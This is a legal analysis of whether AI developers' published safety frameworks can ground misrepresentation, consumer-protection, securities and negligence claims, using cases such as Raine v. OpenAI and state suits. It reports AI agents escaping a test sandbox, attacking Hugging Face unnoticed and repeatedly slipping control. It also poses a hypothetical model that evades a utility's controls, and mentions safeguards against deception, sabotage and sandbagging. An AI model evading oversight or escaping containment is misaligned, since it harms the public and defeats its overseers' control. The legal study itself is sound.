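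Justice Chin thought the officials' letters were misleading half-truths because their unreserved praise strongly implied that Gadams was safe around female students. He rejected the officials' argument that they had not lied about the complaints because the letters never mentioned them. The student had never seen the letters, but it was enough that the new district relied on them when it hired Gadams. Chin limited the duty to avoid misrepresentations to those that create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury.

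The decision fits some AI accidents closely. Suppose an electricity company lets a model run part of its network because the developer stated in its release report that outside specialists had tested whether the model tries to evade human control, but nobody ran the test. The model evades the company's controls and cuts off the power, and a woman on a home ventilator is badly injured. She has never heard of the developer, but the company relied on the report much as the school district relied on the letters. She would still have to prove that the company would have refused the model without that statement, and that the developer should have expected such a failure to endanger people like her.

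The hospital patient has a harder case. The developer itself released the model, and the criminal presumably didn't care whether anyone had tested it. The patient would need to find an intermediary, such as a cloud company that gave the criminal access to the model only because the developer had falsely claimed that the model passed its tests. The criminal's role would not necessarily defeat the claim, since Gadams's alleged crime did not defeat Randi W.'s claim.

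The patient might instead argue that state officials relied on the framework when they decided not to regulate the developer more strictly. Section 311 concerns harm from an action, and a decision not to regulate more strictly is not clearly one. It would also be very difficult to prove what the officials would have done if they had known the truth.

If the developer's only statement was a sincere promise of future testing, the patient cannot use section 310 or 311, no matter who relied on the promise, because breaking an honest promise does not make it a false statement. Vague reassurance may not be enough either. Chin's opinion cites *Yanase v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (1989), in which a negligent misrepresentation claim failed against a motoring club whose guidebook had endorsed a motel without making any positive assertion about the safety of the neighbourhood.

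Other states may not follow *Randi W.* A New York appeals court rejected a similar claim about a teacher's reference in *Cohen v. Wales* (1987), reasoning that someone else was responsible for the hiring. A developer in New York could likewise argue that the electricity company was responsible for deciding to use the model.

### Consumer protection law

California's Unfair Competition Law avoids some of these problems. A plaintiff can challenge a statement that is likely to deceive members of the public, without proving that the company knew it was false. The state's False Advertising Law works in much the same way. It is unclear whether these laws cover safety frameworks, which most people would not think of as advertisements.

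The closest authority is *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). After reporters alleged in 1996 and 1997 that factories making Nike's shoes mistreated and underpaid their workers, Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that some of these statements were false. Nike argued that its statements had full constitutional protection as free speech because they were part of a public debate.

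The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. Justice Kennard considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, it wanted to influence people who bought them, and it was describing facts about its own operations. Its statements were therefore commercial speech, which the state may prohibit if false or misleading. Nike's views on general questions such as the merits of globalisation remained fully protected. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, as the Cato Institute recounts.

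A framework easily meets two of Kennard's three criteria, because the developer sells AI services and is describing its own safety practices. The third criterion, the audience, is less clear. A developer could argue that it wrote the framework for regulators because the law required it to, not to attract customers. That argument is much weaker if its sales staff send the framework to customers or its website advertises the testing. A false statement about testing would not be protected just because the same document includes protected opinion, such as a view on how governments should regulate AI.

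Kasky could not bring the same lawsuit today unless he had lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a limit on private claims that California voters adopted in 2004 through Proposition 64. The California Supreme Court interpreted this requirement in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset had sold locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained Taiwanese screws or pins, or parts assembled in Mexico. The court held that buyers who said they would not have bought the locks without the label could sue, even though the locks worked.

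A customer who chose an AI model because of a false testing claim could make the same argument. A business could too, since the court remarked in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* that an organisation tricked into buying a product would clearly have the right to sue. The hospital patient almost certainly could not, because voters wanted to exclude people with no business dealings with the company. Private plaintiffs can recover only the money they paid, so a subscriber who paid $20 a month for a year could get back at most $240.

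### Securities law

Investors can sue for much larger sums, but they have to prove more. A plaintiff suing for securities fraud under federal Rule 10b-5 must show a material misrepresentation or omission, made knowingly or recklessly, in connection with buying or selling a security. The plaintiff must also prove reliance on the misrepresentation and a financial loss caused by it.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, considered a violation of a company's ethics code in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the code. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation concluded that he had falsified expense reports and lied about his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and shareholders sued, alleging a loss of $10 billion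 and arguing that Hurd's conduct had made the code false.

The court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit. Judge Christensen called such codes "inherently aspirational", because they express a view of how people should behave and do not guarantee that everyone will. The shareholders lost even though some of the code was in the present tense, including a statement that the company maintained accurate business records. Christensen worried that treating such statements as factual claims would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

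This reasoning would defeat a claim based on "we are committed to testing our models rigorously". It applies much less well to "outside specialists tested this model for two weeks", which anyone with the records could check. Christensen also acknowledged that the case would have been closer if Hurd's misconduct had resembled an earlier scandal at the company, because investors might then have read the code as a promise not to repeat it. A developer that published a specific safeguard in response to an accident could face the same argument if it later dropped the safeguard.

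The second reason for the decision is worse for plaintiffs. Christensen held that the code was not material, partly because federal regulations had required Hewlett-Packard to publish one. A developer could make the same argument about a framework that SB 53 required it to publish. But SB 53 does not require the developer to promise outside testing, or to claim falsely that the testing took place. A reasonable investor could also care a great deal about a false claim of testing if the truth might lead to lawsuits or the withdrawal of a major product.

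English courts are cautious about imposing liability for documents that a statute requires. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on its audited accounts when buying shares. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company, not to guide investment decisions. If a customer or investor sued over a careless mistake in a framework that a developer had to publish, an English court might similarly consider why the law required publication when deciding whether the developer owed them a duty of care.

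### How close are the privacy-policy cases?

The nearest precedent for enforcing a company's published promises comes from privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. For example, it alleged that the photo app developer Everalbum deceived users about what would happen to their pictures after they deactivated their accounts. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports two similar cases, in which GoodRx and BetterHelp allegedly disclosed data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential.

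In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce them, noting that the agency had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data. The FTC also considers a statement's overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so careful qualifications may not protect a company whose general message is misleading.

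The agency has since become more selective about AI cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that it still pursues concrete false claims but has abandoned broader theories. The agency took action against Workado for allegedly exaggerating how well its software could detect AI-written text. But in December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the order rested on the possibility that customers would use the service to write fake reviews. A developer that lied about its tests would resemble Workado more than Rytr, because it would have made a concrete false claim.

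A misrepresentation claim is harder to base on a safety framework than on a privacy policy. A privacy policy tells customers what a company will do with their own data, so a broken promise directly affects the people who received it. A safety framework mostly concerns dangers to the public, and many customers might choose the same chatbot whether or not anyone had tested its ability to help build biological weapons. The FTC must show that a misleading statement was material to consumers, which is easier when the statement concerns their medical records.

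A company can deceive people even in a document that the law requires it to publish. California, for example, has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy since 2004, and such a policy can still be deceptive. But compulsion does matter under *Kasky*, because it weakens the inference that a developer wrote its framework to win customers.

The privacy cases also offer limited help to private plaintiffs. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deceptive practices, and it does not have to prove that any particular consumer relied on the statement. As Kelley Drye concedes, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so they produced few court decisions on how to interpret a disputed promise. States have similar powers, and some also let consumers sue.

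### How does this claim compare with negligence?

A plaintiff suing for negligence can use a framework as evidence without showing that anything in it was false, but one suing for misrepresentation must prove a false statement, because that statement is the alleged wrong.

| | Negligence | Fraud or negligent misrepresentation | California's Unfair Competition Law | Securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
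| What the developer did wrong | Took less than reasonable care | Made a false or misleading statement, knowingly or carelessly | Made a statement likely to deceive the public | Made a materially false or misleading statement, knowingly or recklessly |
| Whose reliance matters | Nobody's | The plaintiff's or, for physical injury, sometimes another person's | The buyer's | The investor's, though courts may presume it |
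| Who can usually sue | People with physical injuries or property damage | People who relied on the statement, and some injured bystanders | People who lost money or property | People who bought or sold the shares |
| Effect of vague wording | Removes some evidence | Usually defeats the claim | Usually defeats the claim | Usually defeats the claim |

Causation can be easier to prove in a misrepresentation claim. The hospital patient has to show what the skipped test would have found. The woman on the ventilator could instead show that the electricity company would not have used the model if it had known the model was untested. The developer might respond that the model would have passed, so the false claim did not cause her injury. She would then need much of the same technical evidence as the patient, but her initial argument would still be simpler.

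A misrepresentation claim can also help a business that lost only money, which would have little chance of winning in negligence. If a bank paid extra for a model because the developer lied about outside testing, the bank could sue for fraud even if the developer's own tests had been adequate.

Negligence is still the better claim for most injured people, because it covers a developer that made a sincere promise and then acted carelessly. Vague wording is also less of an obstacle in negligence. In *Negligence & AI* (2026), the litigator Elizabeth Och warns companies that plaintiffs may cite even aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. A jury in a negligence case might hear the sentence "we are committed to testing our models rigorously", even though a judge would dismiss a fraud claim based on it.

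Phrases such as "we aim to" and "we may revise this policy" protect a developer mainly against claims about its promises. They make it harder to show that the developer misstated its intentions, and less reasonable for a customer to assume that its practices would never change. They are not a defence if the developer falsely reports that a test has taken place.

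## How have lawsuits used safety frameworks so far?

Plaintiffs have used safety frameworks mainly as supporting evidence that a developer, usually OpenAI, put speed ahead of safety. People who sue over conversations with chatbots have relied more on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Two state attorneys general have focused on whether OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. These plaintiffs still have to prove most of what they allege.

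| Lawsuit | Filed | Main claims | Published statements at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Product liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | Preparedness Framework; rules for ChatGPT's behaviour; test results |
| Lines v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Product liability, negligence, unfair competition, negligent undertaking | Rules for ChatGPT's behaviour |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Preparedness Framework; pledge of computing power; claims about testing |
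| California v. OpenAI | November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing |
| Public Citizen and others v. five AI developers | November 2026 | Unfair competition | Company leaders' warnings about AI |

### Raine v. OpenAI: a rushed launch

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

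In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned that Google would present a new model on May 14. They say this left one week for safety testing that should have taken months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

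OpenAI's safety framework at the time, the Preparedness Framework, comes up only briefly in this account. The Raines allege that it required highly qualified experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively, and that the company dismayed employees by treating the framework as an afterthought.

This allegation has gaps as proof of negligence. The Raines do not allege in that passage that OpenAI had classified GPT-4o as high-risk, so the requirement may not have applied. The framework also dealt with catastrophic risks, and an auditor checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon would probably not have noticed how it talked to a suicidal teenager. The allegation is better evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety, which could matter for punitive damages.

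### The rules for ChatGPT's behaviour

The Raines rely much more heavily on the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should respond to users. Much of the same law applies to it even though it isn't a safety framework, because it is an internal rule that OpenAI chose to publish.

According to the Raines, OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide twice. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse inappropriate requests, including requests for self-harm content. The first Model Spec replaced those guidelines in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch. Under the Spec, the model was supposed to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not change or quit the conversation. In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section about taking extra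 care in risky situations.

This argument from a published rule is stronger than the one about the Preparedness Framework, because the earlier rule dealt with the same danger that led to Adam's death. It also suggests that OpenAI knew about the danger and had a workable precaution against it. The Raines add that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics and film scripts.

OpenAI could dispute the Raines' reading of the 2022 guidelines, though. The Raines say that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A model could follow that rule and still talk to someone in distress. OpenAI could also argue that abruptly ending such a conversation may hurt someone with nobody else to talk to. The Raines have some support for a different approach from a group of clinicians, who recommended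 in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to people who can help.

The Raines also argue that the Model Spec contradicted itself because OpenAI wrote it in a hurry. They allege that ChatGPT followed the instruction to keep the conversation going but broke the one not to encourage self-harm. If a jury accepts this, showing that the model followed the published rules will do little to help OpenAI, because the Raines also blame the rules.

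### OpenAI's answer and its published test results

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI (2025) said that the family's original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

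These arguments are mostly about causation. On breach, Times of AI reports that OpenAI also said GPT-4o had gone through extensive mental health evaluations before launch. Records of those evaluations would be much better evidence of care than a general commitment to safety, and the Raines would want to know how long the tests took and what they covered.

A developer in OpenAI's position could also cite its published safety scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which applied when GPT-4o launched, committed the company to keeping a "Scorecard" of its models' risks before and after safeguards. A good score would help show that OpenAI had followed its process. But the framework covered catastrophic risk, so the score would be weak evidence that OpenAI had tested how the model handled conversations about suicide.

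Published scores can also help plaintiffs. The Raines infer from OpenAI's safety report on a later model, GPT-5, that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests in the category for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested it in longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. By March 2025 Adam was allegedly spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, so the longer tests were closer to how he used it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

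OpenAI can reply that developing a better test in 2025 does not prove that a reasonable company would have used one in May 2024. Whether this argument succeeds may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew in May 2024 and whether other developers were already running longer tests.

### Other lawsuits over injuries

Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations about GPT-4o's launch. Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In his lawsuit, Tech Justice Law (2025) accuses Altman of putting a rushed release ahead of vulnerable users' safety. The organisation announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

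Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then his wish to die. Two of his claims use arguments that a plaintiff could adapt to a safety framework.

One claim is negligence per se. California forbids people to practise medicine without a licence. Since January 2026, it has also forbidden AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Lines's lawyers argue that negligence per se does not depend on whether the newer law lets private people sue. The patient in the hospital case would make the same argument about SB 53.

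A ruling for Lines on this point would therefore give the hospital patient only limited help, because lawmakers decided what the medical rules require, while each developer decides what its own framework requires. Timing is also a problem for Lines, because the newer law took effect nine months after his suicide attempt. SB 53 took effect on the same day as that law, so Lines, the Raines and Brooks could not easily use it either.

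Lines's other unusual claim is against Altman personally, for negligent undertaking. Lines alleges that OpenAI had assigned its safety teams to test GPT-4o, and that Altman took over and ordered them to finish within days. Increased risk is hard to show in most undertaking claims over a skipped precaution, but Lines can argue that Altman's involvement increased it, because the safety teams would allegedly have tested the model for longer without him.

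### Florida: a framework as a measure of adequate testing

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on June 1, 2026. It brought ten claims and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. OpenAI could answer that "adequate" is a matter of opinion. The Preparedness Framework helps Florida because it offers a more definite measure, which OpenAI chose itself. If OpenAI called its testing adequate while knowing that it had skipped tests the framework required, that description looks much less like an honest opinion.

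Florida also accuses OpenAI of breaking a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team researching how to control advanced AI. The team reportedly received 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware. A percentage is far easier to check than a claim of adequate testing. But to prove fraud, Florida needs evidence that OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge. The state may also struggle to show that the pledge mattered to people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework.

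The state also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence of what the company knew. In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes if a user asked for something unsafe. Florida argues that OpenAI had therefore known for years that its product could help violent people, such as the man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

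OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss a separate federal lawsuit over that shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The technical report does not fully rebut that defence, because it is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw misuse of this general kind, but not that it could have identified this man. A court would have to decide which kind of knowledge creates a duty.

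Much of the evidence about GPT-4o's testing is still second-hand. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to "reports". Florida repeats their passage about the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and cites a July 2024 news article for an employee's remark that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Lines's lawyers refer at one point to "Sam's death" although Lines is alive, apparently because they adapted the passage from another case. Several complaints may therefore rest on the same few articles. Test records and sworn testimony from employees would be much stronger evidence, and the plaintiffs can ask for both in discovery.

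### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and kept them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta argues that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has also allegedly admitted to the state that it lost control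 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta summarises these assurances in the opening paragraphs, but OpenAI's exact words will matter at trial. "Robust monitoring" is close to puffery, but a claim of constant oversight is a statement of fact, and an attack that went unnoticed for days is good evidence that it was false. The internal policies could help show that OpenAI knew what proper oversight involved and that it wasn't providing it.

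The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. California could still rely on a violation of SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, but it has good reasons not to depend on one. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the nuisance claim lets the state ask for an order that ends the danger, while SB 53 provides mainly for penalties.

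KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had already described a gap in SB 53. According to the article, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is stronger than the second. Under SB 53, an incident is also reportable, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to this category, but only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that behaviour. KQED reports that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply,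 although it would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk.

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, it still had to comply with its own framework, whether or not anyone was hurt. That included any promises it had made about the risks of using models internally.

### What did OpenAI's framework require for GPT-5.3-Codex?

An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to decide whether a developer has complied. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model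 from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

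The California Attorney General's Office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. If the state sued, the court would first have to decide what the framework meant. The state would argue that OpenAI could easily have listed autonomy as a second condition if it had wanted one. OpenAI would probably appeal to the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act independently for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. Internal drafts and emails might show what the framework's writers intended and how OpenAI staff understood the requirement before they had a model to release.

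The timing of OpenAI's explanation would also matter. The Midas Project argues that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. The state could add that the explanation changed the rule, in which case SB 53 may have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and justify the change. OpenAI would say that it had only explained what the rule already meant.

Courts have no settled method for interpreting a safety framework. They often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and it would make sense to read a framework the same way, because the developer alone chooses the words. This would also give developers a reason to write clearly. Courts are wary of penalising a company for breaking a rule whose meaning it could not have known in advance, but that objection is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

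Even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the parties would still disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot prove the model lacks autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In court, though, the state would normally have to prove the violation, so the uncertainty would help OpenAI unless the framework required it to rule out autonomy before omitting the safeguards.

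SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a developer says about its compliance, but not the compliance itself. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread the ambiguous wording, the exception could protect it from a penalty for claiming that it had complied, but not from one for failing to comply. In a fraud case, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI did not believe its own interpretation.

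A negligence claim depends much less on the framework's exact meaning. Suppose a criminal used such a model to attack a hospital. The jury would ask whether a reasonable developer, unsure how independently its model could act, would have added the safeguards anyway. Even on OpenAI's reading, the framework would help prove foreseeability and feasibility.

The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In a similar dispute about a newer model, the parties could therefore start by arguing over which document applies.

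### Asking a court to enforce a framework

Most plaintiffs want to use a framework to prove that a developer did something wrong, but a plaintiff in Hawaii has asked a court to make OpenAI follow one. The plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, describes a lawsuit that seeks a pause in the state until the company adopts safety measures it has itself called necessary. These include its published framework and its pledge to devote 20% of its resources to safety research.

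OpenAI would find it harder to call the requested measures unreasonable or impossible if it has already endorsed them. But a court order must be clear enough for the company to know whether it is obeying, so a judge could more easily order OpenAI to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety than to use "appropriate" safeguards. The judge would also have to decide whether OpenAI could revise its framework while the order was in force.

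On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but unlike a detailed framework, they do not identify a precaution that a company failed to take.

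The nonprofits must also show that the companies' practices cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission. That ruling may let the nonprofits sue, but persuading a judge to stop an industry's research would be much harder.

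### Why no jury has weighed the evidence in Garcia

The best-known ruling in a chatbot case is a pretrial decision in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, Bloomberg Government reports. The ruling did not concern a safety framework, and the parties later settled.

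At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. The judge did not have to decide whether the company had been careless, or how much its public statements about safety should count against it. A judge in the Raine case could likewise let the negligence claim proceed without deciding how much the Preparedness Framework proves.

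That question would come up later, if OpenAI's lawyers tried to exclude the framework from the trial or asked the judge to instruct the jury that it was not the legal standard. In California, *Dillenbeck* would help the Raines oppose exclusion, as long as the requirement they rely on is specific and relevant to Adam's death. Even a verdict for the family might not show how much the framework mattered, because juries rarely explain their decisions.

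## Does the threat of liability give developers a reason to promise less?

The threat of liability gives developers a reason to promise less, because a plaintiff can use a broken promise as evidence. It also gives them reasons to test more carefully and to keep the promises they have made. Which of these reasons matters most for a particular promise depends largely on how likely the developer is to break it and on what its rivals promise.

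### What a cautious lawyer would advise

Suppose the developer in the hospital case drafts a framework that promises two weeks of outside testing before every release. The engineers tell the developer's lawyer that they can do this unless the testers are busy or a launch is urgent. Keeping the promise may help the developer a little at a trial, but if the developer breaks it, the patient's lawyer will read the promise to the jury. The developer's lawyer will probably suggest promising only what the engineers are certain to do.

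Och, the Hogan Lovells litigator who warned that plaintiffs may cite aspirational public statements, gave similar advice in April 2026. She concluded that companies' AI policies should be "realistic, risk-tiered and demonstrably implemented rather than purely aspirational", not that companies should avoid having them. The law firm ZwillGen tells developers to gather their policies into one framework and follow it rigorously, because misleading statements may now lead to civil liability.

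This advice can make frameworks weaker or more honest, depending on what the developer would have done anyway. If a developer has never managed more than two days of testing, deleting its promise of two weeks only corrects a false impression. But a developer that would have tested for the full two weeks nine times out of ten also has a reason to delete the promise, and then the public loses a commitment that the developer would usually have kept.

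A developer could also follow Och's advice by hiring more testers, so that its conduct matches its words. She leaves that choice to the company, but editing a sentence costs almost nothing, while two weeks of outside testing may cost millions of dollars.

The words "risk-tiered" suggest a compromise in which the developer promises the two weeks only for models that reach a higher tier of cyber capability. This promise is narrower but just as precise, and the developer is more likely to keep it.

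### Investigating less, disclosing less and promising less

A developer that fears lawsuits could respond in three ways. It could skip a cybersecurity test, so that it never learns what the model can do. It could run the test and keep an alarming result to itself. Or it could publish the result but leave the test out of its framework, so that nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise. Most of the legal scholarship is about the first two responses, investigating less and disclosing less, so it doesn't directly show that companies promise less.

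*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) is the classic account of why companies investigate less. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If it does none, the victim usually can't prove causation, so the manufacturer has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it finds a hazard, it gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked.

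Some courts protect a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art research and still missed a hazard. Wagner considers this an unreliable reward for research, because plaintiffs typically choose where to sue and not every state accepts the defence. A manufacturer whose research falls slightly short of the standard also loses the protection, and plaintiffs can then use its findings against it.

Wagner reported that more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research, and thought liability rules were partly responsible. The figure does not show how much of this gap was due to liability, since testing also costs money and regulators often failed to require it. In a later article, *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024), she argues that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products.

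Margaret Berger, another scholar of toxic torts, explained in 1997 why a corporation might rationally choose not to test its products and disclose the results. Ramakrishnan draws on both scholars in discussing AI. Market pressure already discourages companies from looking for bad news about their products, and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. A developer that investigates a risk can cite that work as evidence of care. But its records may also help a plaintiff prove causation, and they show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

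Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can order tests of chemicals and recalls of cars, but no comparable regulator oversees AI development. Society also depends heavily on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. The disclosure laws help only partly, since none requires a particular test.

The comparison with chemicals has limits, though. Wagner acknowledges that causation is much easier to prove when an injury appears immediately or is typical of one product. A family with a transcript of a chatbot's conversations doesn't need the developer's research to show what the chatbot told their child. Ignorance protects a developer better when an attack leaves little evidence of which model was used. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer lets anyone download its model's weights, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to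 show that the attacker used that model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. Fear of liability could therefore encourage developers to release weights, which is the riskier option.

The threat of liability can lead companies to disclose less, as it has in cybersecurity. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that lawyers overseeing cyberattack investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the information could come up in a lawsuit. This is one reason insurers have struggled to learn which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that more liability for AI could have similar results, with insurers demanding "symbolic safeguards" that reduce legal exposure without making AI safer.

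SB 53's ban on misleading statements might discourage disclosure too. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the safest response to the ban is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the law probably requires developers to publish fairly detailed information about that risk, so a penalty for false statements does more good than harm. The first reader answered that the publication requirement does not apply to podcasts and blog posts. That seems right, because the law does not require executives to give interviews, but the ban covers what they say in them. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce the worry, though a cautious lawyer may still advise against speaking.

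A developer can promise less without investigating or disclosing less. But a promise to run a test gives the developer a reason to run it. If lawyers remove the promise, skipping the test carries less legal risk, and the developer is more tempted to avoid learning what it would show.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a strong promise is legally worth making. Suppose someone has sued a developer. If its framework contains only a weak promise, such as "appropriate testing", the developer has a 30% chance of being found liable. If the framework contains a strong promise, such as two weeks of outside testing, the chance is 20% if the developer kept the promise and 60% if it didn't.

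Let *q* be the chance that the developer misses the strong promise. Its overall chance of liability with that promise is:

20% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q* = 20% + 40% × *q*

The strong promise is better if this is less than 30%, which requires *q* to be under 25%. On these numbers, a developer that expects to break the strong promise one time in three should choose the weak one.

Now suppose that courts also compare the developer with its rivals, several of which make the strong promise. The weak promise then looks worse and leads to liability 45% of the time. If the other figures stay the same, the strong promise is better whenever 20% + 40% × *q* is less than 45%, so the threshold for *q* rises to 62.5%.

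| Chance of missing the strong promise | Chance of liability with the strong promise | Better choice if the weak promise leads to liability 30% of the time | Better choice if it leads to liability 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | Strong | Strong |
| 25% | 30% | Equal | Strong |
| 40% | 36% | Weak | Strong |
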